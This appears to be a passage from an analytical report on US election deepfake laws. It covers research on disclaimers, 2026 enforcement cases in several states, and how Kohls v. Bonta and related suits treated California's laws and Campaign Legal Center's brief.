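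Later experiments tested whether labels make content less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI model had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect, although most participants believed the labels. This result may not apply to deepfakes, because a written argument can be sound whoever wrote it, but a fake confession gives viewers no reason to believe it once they know it is fake.

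Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched deepfake videos of someone admitting to a crime or other wrongdoing. Warnings reduced the videos' influence in some cases but did not remove it. Some participants who believed the warning and knew the video was fake still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

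The samples were small and the people in the videos were not candidates in a real race, so the size of the effect in an election is uncertain. The result is still evidence that disclaimers don't fully solve the problem. Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) notes that most states with laws let a fabricated ad keep circulating if it carries a warning. This evidence appears to strengthen CLC's case for banning the worst fakes and weaken its case for relying on labels for the rest.

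### The laws in use

CLC's main example of a disclosure law working, which it cites in its brief, comes from Indiana. In 2024 Mike Braun, the Republican candidate for governor, ran a TV ad with a doctored picture in which supporters of his opponent, Jennifer McCormick, seemed to hold signs reading "No Gas Stoves!" The ad first ran without the disclaimer that Indiana requires, and the campaign then ran it with one. The success was modest, because the doctored picture stayed in the ad and anyone who saw only the first version never saw the disclaimer.

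A June 2026 ad for Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan, showed him driving a tractor towards a fallen Governor Gretchen Whitmer (Hermani, 2026, *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?*). At the end, an AI version of the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, told viewers that the video depicted "speech and conduct that did not occur". The ad seems to have given voters the information the law is meant to provide while using the disclaimer for another joke at a Democrat's expense. By mid-July, AI ads had led to only one campaign finance complaint in the state.

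Colorado's disclosure rules had a proper test in August 2026, when state senator Cathy Kipp filed a complaint under the 2024 law. Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law* described it as the first. The Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, had posted a video in which an AI version of Kipp, working as a supermarket cashier, refuses to give a customer change and says the money should go to education.

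The video carried the disclaimer "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" A hearing officer found it deficient because it was smaller than the other text and stayed on screen for about three seconds. He still dismissed the complaint because the law exempts satire and parody, according to Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026). The statute defines neither term, so he had to decide what they covered. The outlet reported his ruling on 25 November, three weeks after the election, when two other deepfake complaints were still awaiting review.

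The satire exemption also ended the complaints in Montana. Gallus (2026), in *Declaration of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus*, told a federal court that he had accepted three complaints against Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator who coordinated ads for a political committee. He had little precedent, and after his staff did some research, he concluded that the material was exempt as satire or parody and that the complaints should be dismissed. In September 2026, a federal judge found that the complaints had still given Bartel and the committee good reason to fear enforcement. She barred the state from enforcing the law against their ads, as Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*.

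Other candidates in the 2026 midterms relied on lawyers' letters and complaints. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) describes several of these. In Wisconsin, Congressman Derrick Van Orden posted a video on X in which an AI version of his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, promised to take advantage of corruption. Her lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter, and he replied with an AI video of a duck yelling "cease and desist". Wisconsin's disclosure law covers paid messages, so it probably would not help Cooke if he posted the clip for free. In North Carolina, a state senate candidate sent a similar letter although the state has no law on AI in campaign ads.

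In Texas, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint in September against the incumbent, Dan Patrick, whose ads showed an AI version of her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". The state's 30-day ban began on 4 October for the November vote, but Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign later removed the ads, and a spokesperson called the video "obvious parody". The complaint may have contributed to the removal, but Walker does not report that any court ordered it.

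No court appears to have ordered a removal under a state election deepfake law in the 2026 midterms, and no one appears to have been prosecuted under one, even in Minnesota. Campaigns may have obeyed the laws or avoided deepfakes because of them, which would leave few cases to report. Nobody can measure that deterrent effect from complaints alone.

New York prosecutors have used a much older law, against forgery, in a case over AI election material. In June 2026 they charged Jonathan Rinaldi, a Republican who had lost a city council race the previous year, according to ABC News' *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* (2026). They allege that he posted fake endorsements, a fabricated *New York Post* story, and an AI-altered photo in which a Democratic councilman seemed to shake his hand. Rinaldi would neither confirm nor deny making the posts, and called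 the case an attack on free speech. New York's deepfake law, adopted in 2024, lets a targeted candidate ask a court to block such material, but the forgery charges came only after the election.

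## How have the laws, and CLC's defence of them, fared in court?

Federal judges have ruled against election deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, mainly on First Amendment free speech grounds. CLC appears to have filed a brief in only one of those cases, *Kohls v. Bonta*, and the side it supported lost.

### The legal tests

How strictly a judge reviews a law often decides whether it survives. Under strict scrutiny, the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Judges normally apply this test to laws that single out speech for its subject or viewpoint.

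Courts usually review election disclosure rules, such as a requirement to name an ad's sponsor, under exacting scrutiny. The rule must be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored, but the state doesn't have to show that it chose the least restrictive rule available. A disclaimer requirement is therefore easier to defend than a ban if the judge treats it as ordinary election disclosure.

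Plaintiffs can also choose whether to challenge a law in general, which is called a facial challenge, or only its use against a particular person, which is called an as-applied challenge. Facial challenges are usually harder to win, because most laws have some valid uses. In free speech cases, judges weigh a law's unconstitutional uses against the constitutional ones. The plaintiffs in *Kohls* brought both kinds of challenge.

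### Kohls v. Bonta

Christopher Kohls makes satirical political videos under the name "Mr Reagan". On 26 July 2024 he posted one, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Newsom responded on X that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 on 17 September, and Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

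Judge John Mendez granted Kohls a preliminary injunction on 2 October, before the election. In that order, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2024) accepted that California had a valid interest in protecting elections but found AB 2839 too broad, and said the remedy for false political speech was more speech. The injunction barred the state from enforcing any of AB 2839 except its rule on disclaimers in audio-only media. California did not appeal.

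The case summary *Kohls v. Bonta* (Pollard, 2025), which includes the court's docket, lists further suits by the satirical website The Babylon Bee and the content creator Kelly Chang Rickert on 30 September, by Elon Musk's X on 14 November, and by the video platform Rumble on 27 November. Mendez combined them all with Kohls's case by the end of the year. X and Rumble challenged AB 2655, the law for large platforms, and California agreed in November not to enforce it while the case continued.

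#### The platform law

Mendez struck down AB 2655 first, relying on a federal statute rather than the First Amendment. That statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, generally prevents states from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. On 5 August 2025, Mendez ruled from the bench that Section 230 overrides AB 2655, which would have allowed lawsuits against platforms for failing to remove or label other people's posts. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars the state from enforcing any of the law against X and Rumble. Mendez did not decide the companies' constitutional claims.

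California then promised not to enforce AB 2655 against any other platform, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), that promise ends if an appeals court overturns the judgment.

The state appealed on 19 September 2025. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, represents most of the remaining plaintiffs. According to its *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), California argues that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial choice to protect, because they must remove or label whatever the law covers. The state also says that platforms need only act on complaints and don't have to search for deepfakes.

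The plaintiffs reply that Section 230 forbids forcing a platform's choice, and that AB 2655 also requires platforms to find close copies of a reported post. A platform would have 36 hours to answer each complaint. Rumble relies on human reviewers, who would have to know what candidates in obscure local races had said and judge whether a fake was satire. A cautious platform would probably delete the post. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* (2026) reported that X had also asked the appeals court to keep the block in place.

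The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, does not appear to have ruled. If it agrees with Mendez about Section 230, it may not decide the First Amendment question, although the plaintiffs have asked it to consider free speech as a separate reason to rule for them.

#### The ban on deceptive content

Mendez ruled on AB 2839 on 29 August 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), he found that the law singled out speech about particular subjects, such as candidates and voting machines. It punished fakes that might harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, but not flattering or reassuring ones, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. The law also had easier rules for broadcasters, and for candidates who posted fakes of themselves,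 than for people like Kohls. Even California agreed that the ban had to meet strict scrutiny.

The state compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows. Mendez thought it went much further. The law covered content that was merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and did not require anyone to have relied on the fake or suffered an injury. It also let any recipient sue, even over a repost, while only the person defamed can bring a defamation suit.

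He also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and anger others, so a speaker couldn't know whether it was likely to harm the candidate. At the August hearing, California's lawyer would not take a position on whether AB 2839 covered Kohls's Harris video, although the state had earlier argued that a voter could have thought it was real.

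The permanent injunction is narrower than this reasoning, because it protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. The 2024 injunction had no such limit. The order doesn't stop a candidate from suing another speaker under AB 2839, though the ruling would give a judge good reason to dismiss the case. California did not appeal, as Alliance Defending Freedom noted in March 2026, so no higher court has reviewed Mendez's reasoning.

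### CLC's argument and the judge's reasoning

CLC entered the case late, asking on 4 June 2025 to file its brief. Mendez agreed two days later but warned, as he had warned other outside groups, that he would ignore arguments that duplicated those of the parties. In 2024 he had refused a brief from Protect Democracy, CLC's partner in its comment to the FEC.

Mendez's ruling on AB 2839 does not mention CLC's brief. It does discuss a brief from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which also supported the law and compared it to laws against impersonating officials. Mendez used against the state the group's concession that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly". The ruling does not show whether he found CLC's points repetitive or unpersuasive, but California made some of the same arguments, and he answered those.

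Campaign Legal Center defended only AB 2839, and acknowledged that parts of it "may benefit from further refinement".

#### Voters' need for information

California defended AB 2839 as a way to protect elections from fraud. CLC agreed and added another justification, the government's "informational interest" in voters having what they need to judge campaign messages. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted this interest as a reason for campaign finance disclosure. CLC argued that it also justifies banning deceptive fakes, because voters can't weigh a candidate's words unless they can trust that the candidate said them.

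Although Mendez ruled against California, he held that the state had a compelling interest in regulating political deepfakes, citing the New Hampshire robocall and expert evidence that fakes can confuse voters or lead them not to vote. Other states can quote that finding when they defend their own laws.

Mendez then found that California had not used the least restrictive means. He thought people could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. He suggested that a narrower law could cover false statements about when, where or how to vote, or speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting. The state could also limit the right to sue to candidates who had suffered harm, he suggested, or pay for public education about AI.

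The two sides' experts disagreed about fact-checking. California's said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, and to the chatbot Grok. California had the burden of proof, and Mendez found it had not shown that such alternatives would fail.

CLC's brief described the harm well but offered little evidence that corrections don't work. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments on warnings about deepfakes would have helped, but they were not published until 2026.

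The informational interest also supports labels better than bans, because labels inform voters about a message instead of removing it. CLC itself wrote that a disclaimer serves the interest "more directly". But AB 2839 was mainly a ban and required labels only for a few exceptions, so CLC's strongest argument was about the smaller part of the law.

#### Disclaimers and exacting scrutiny

The plaintiffs argued that AB 2839's disclaimer rule forced them to speak. CLC replied that no court had taken this view of an informational disclaimer on election ads, and that exacting scrutiny should apply. It relied on *No on E v. Chiu*, a 2023 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld San Francisco's rule that ads name their sponsor and top donors. The San Francisco notice would have filled 35% of a printed ad by the group that sued in that case. The Supreme Court declined to hear *No on E* in October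 2024.

Mendez had already found in 2024 that AB 2839 probably compelled speech unlawfully, and CLC's argument did not change his mind. He wrote that requiring labels on satire was unlike campaign finance disclosure, and that strict scrutiny would apply even if the two were alike. For the second point, he cited *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to rules requiring social media companies to file reports. He did not mention *No on E*.

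This is probably the part of Mendez's ruling most open to challenge. *No on E* concerned election ads, so if he meant his reasoning to cover ordinary campaign ads too, he needed to explain why that case did not apply. He had a stronger case for treating Kohls differently, because having to label satire may ruin the joke, while a campaign committee can name its donors without spoiling its message.

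Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and AB 2839's size rule made this worse. The label had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video and stay on screen throughout. Internet satire often uses big captions, so a matching label could leave little room for anything else. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute said the required text would not fit on Kohls's videos at all, and Mendez found that it would fill the whole screen in many cases.

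CLC suggested in a footnote that Mendez could read the law as limiting the disclaimer to a set percentage of the ad if the font size was too burdensome. It cited an earlier case in which a judge had capped a San Francisco disclaimer at 40%. That figure was unlikely to reassure Mendez, who relied on a Ninth Circuit decision rejecting a 20% warning label on advertisements as too burdensome.

California made a similar request, asking Mendez to strike out the font rule and keep the rest. He refused because a smaller label would still single out satire and parody, while content made purely to deceive would carry no label. AB 2839 required no label on the more deceptive content because it banned that content outright. A state that required the same modest label on all deceptive election content would avoid this objection, though Mendez would still apply strict scrutiny.

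#### The judgement of other states

Campaign Legal Center used its survey of state laws to argue that lawmakers across the country had seen the same danger. It quoted the Supreme Court's remark in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that such a "broadly shared judgment is entitled to respect". Mendez did not discuss the other states' laws and wrote that California's choice to restrict speech deserved minimal deference.

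*Mansky* was an awkward case for CLC to rely on. The Supreme Court respected the states' shared wish to keep polling places calm, but it struck down Minnesota's ban on political clothing there because the ban lacked clear standards. Mendez cited *Mansky* on that point when he found AB 2839 too vague.

The survey could also have hurt California's case. It shows wide agreement that states should do something about deepfakes, but most of the laws it describes allow deepfakes that carry a disclaimer. So a judge looking for less restrictive alternatives to AB 2839 could have found many in CLC's brief.

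#### Whether to strike down the whole law

Finally, CLC argued that AB 2839 had many legitimate uses and that the plaintiffs had not justified the "strong medicine" of invalidating it in general. For example, the law could apply to a malicious fake of a candidate confessing to a crime, which might already be defamatory.

Mendez agreed that AB 2839 had some constitutional uses but thought they could not save it. He relied on *Iancu v. Brunetti*, a 2019 Supreme Court trademark case, for the principle that a law which discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it. He added that AB 2839 was so broad that its unconstitutional uses would regularly outweigh the valid ones anyway.

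The viewpoint-discrimination argument could threaten many other deepfake laws, because they too cover only fakes that harm candidates. Alliance Defending Freedom makes the same argument against AB 2655, saying the law would permit memes of Trump praying but not memes of Harris in a communist uniform. But defamation law also punishes only harmful falsehoods, and it is not generally considered unconstitutional for that reason. A higher court might decide that a ban tied closely to real harm is not unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination.

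### How far the ruling reaches

A federal district judge in Hawaii permanently blocked that state's law on 30 January 2026 in *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*. The decision doesn't bind judges in other cases, though they can follow it. Alliance Defending Freedom told the Ninth Circuit that AB 2655 should fail strict scrutiny for many of the same reasons as AB 2839 and Hawaii's law.

Hawaii's case may matter more than California's for the rest of the country, because its law appears to have allowed deepfakes that carried a disclaimer, as most state laws do. In September 2026, a federal judge partly blocked Montana's law, which is also a disclosure law. The two cases suggest that allowing labelled deepfakes does not guarantee that a law will survive in court. However, all three states are in the Ninth Circuit, and courts elsewhere may rule differently.

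#### Minnesota

Of the laws still in force, Minnesota's ban is the most similar to AB 2839, since it also covers labelled deepfakes. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it on 27 September 2024 in *Kohls v. Ellison*, and X filed its own challenge, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, in 2025. Neither case had stopped the law by August 2026, when Axios counted it among those in effect.

In a January 2025 opinion in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a judge wrote that people can now spread false political speech "much more easily and much more convincingly" than before. CLC cited this observation as evidence of the threat, but the observation doesn't settle whether the ban is constitutional.

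Minnesota's law differs from AB 2839 in ways that should help the state. Ordinary recipients can't sue. The ban also covers fakes that someone distributes to influence an election, which could include flattering ones, so the argument that it discriminates by viewpoint is weaker. But the ban carries criminal penalties, and the state would still have to explain why labeling the fakes isn't enough.

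Minnesota also faces a difficult precedent. In 2014, the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers the state, applied strict scrutiny to a law against election falsehoods in *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*. A court ruling on the deepfake ban would probably have to address that case before it considered CLC's argument about the informational interest.

#### Texas

Texas's deepfake ban has survived a ruling against the provision next to it. On 4 September 2024, in *Ex parte Stafford*, the state's highest criminal court struck down a ban on knowingly misrepresenting the source of a campaign message to injure a candidate or influence an election. Campaign Legal Center noted in June 2025 that the deepfake provisions remained in effect, and they were still in the election code in August 2026.

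The ruling could still help a defendant. The deepfake ban is in the same section of the code and requires the same intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Prosecutors could answer that a realistic fake video does more harm than a false claim about who sent a message, and that the deepfake ban lasts only 30 days. No court appears to have decided between these arguments.

#### California's second attempt

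California amended its ban through AB 502 in September 2026, without waiting for the Ninth Circuit to rule. The 2025 injunction names only AB 2839, so the plaintiffs may need another ruling to extend its protection to the amended version.

Mendez's ruling suggests which changes to the ban would matter. Removing ordinary recipients' right to sue would address one of his main objections. Removing the font rule for satire would address another, especially if satire no longer needed a label at all. But if the amended law still covers only fakes likely to harm a candidate, the plaintiffs can repeat their viewpoint argument, which Mendez has already accepted.

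The *Kohls* plaintiffs did not challenge AB 730, the 2019 law that California has extended to 2031, so the state could fall back on it if AB 502 fails. AB 730 would also be a better test of CLC's case for disclaimers than AB 2839 was, because a label is enough to make a deceptive clip lawful under it.
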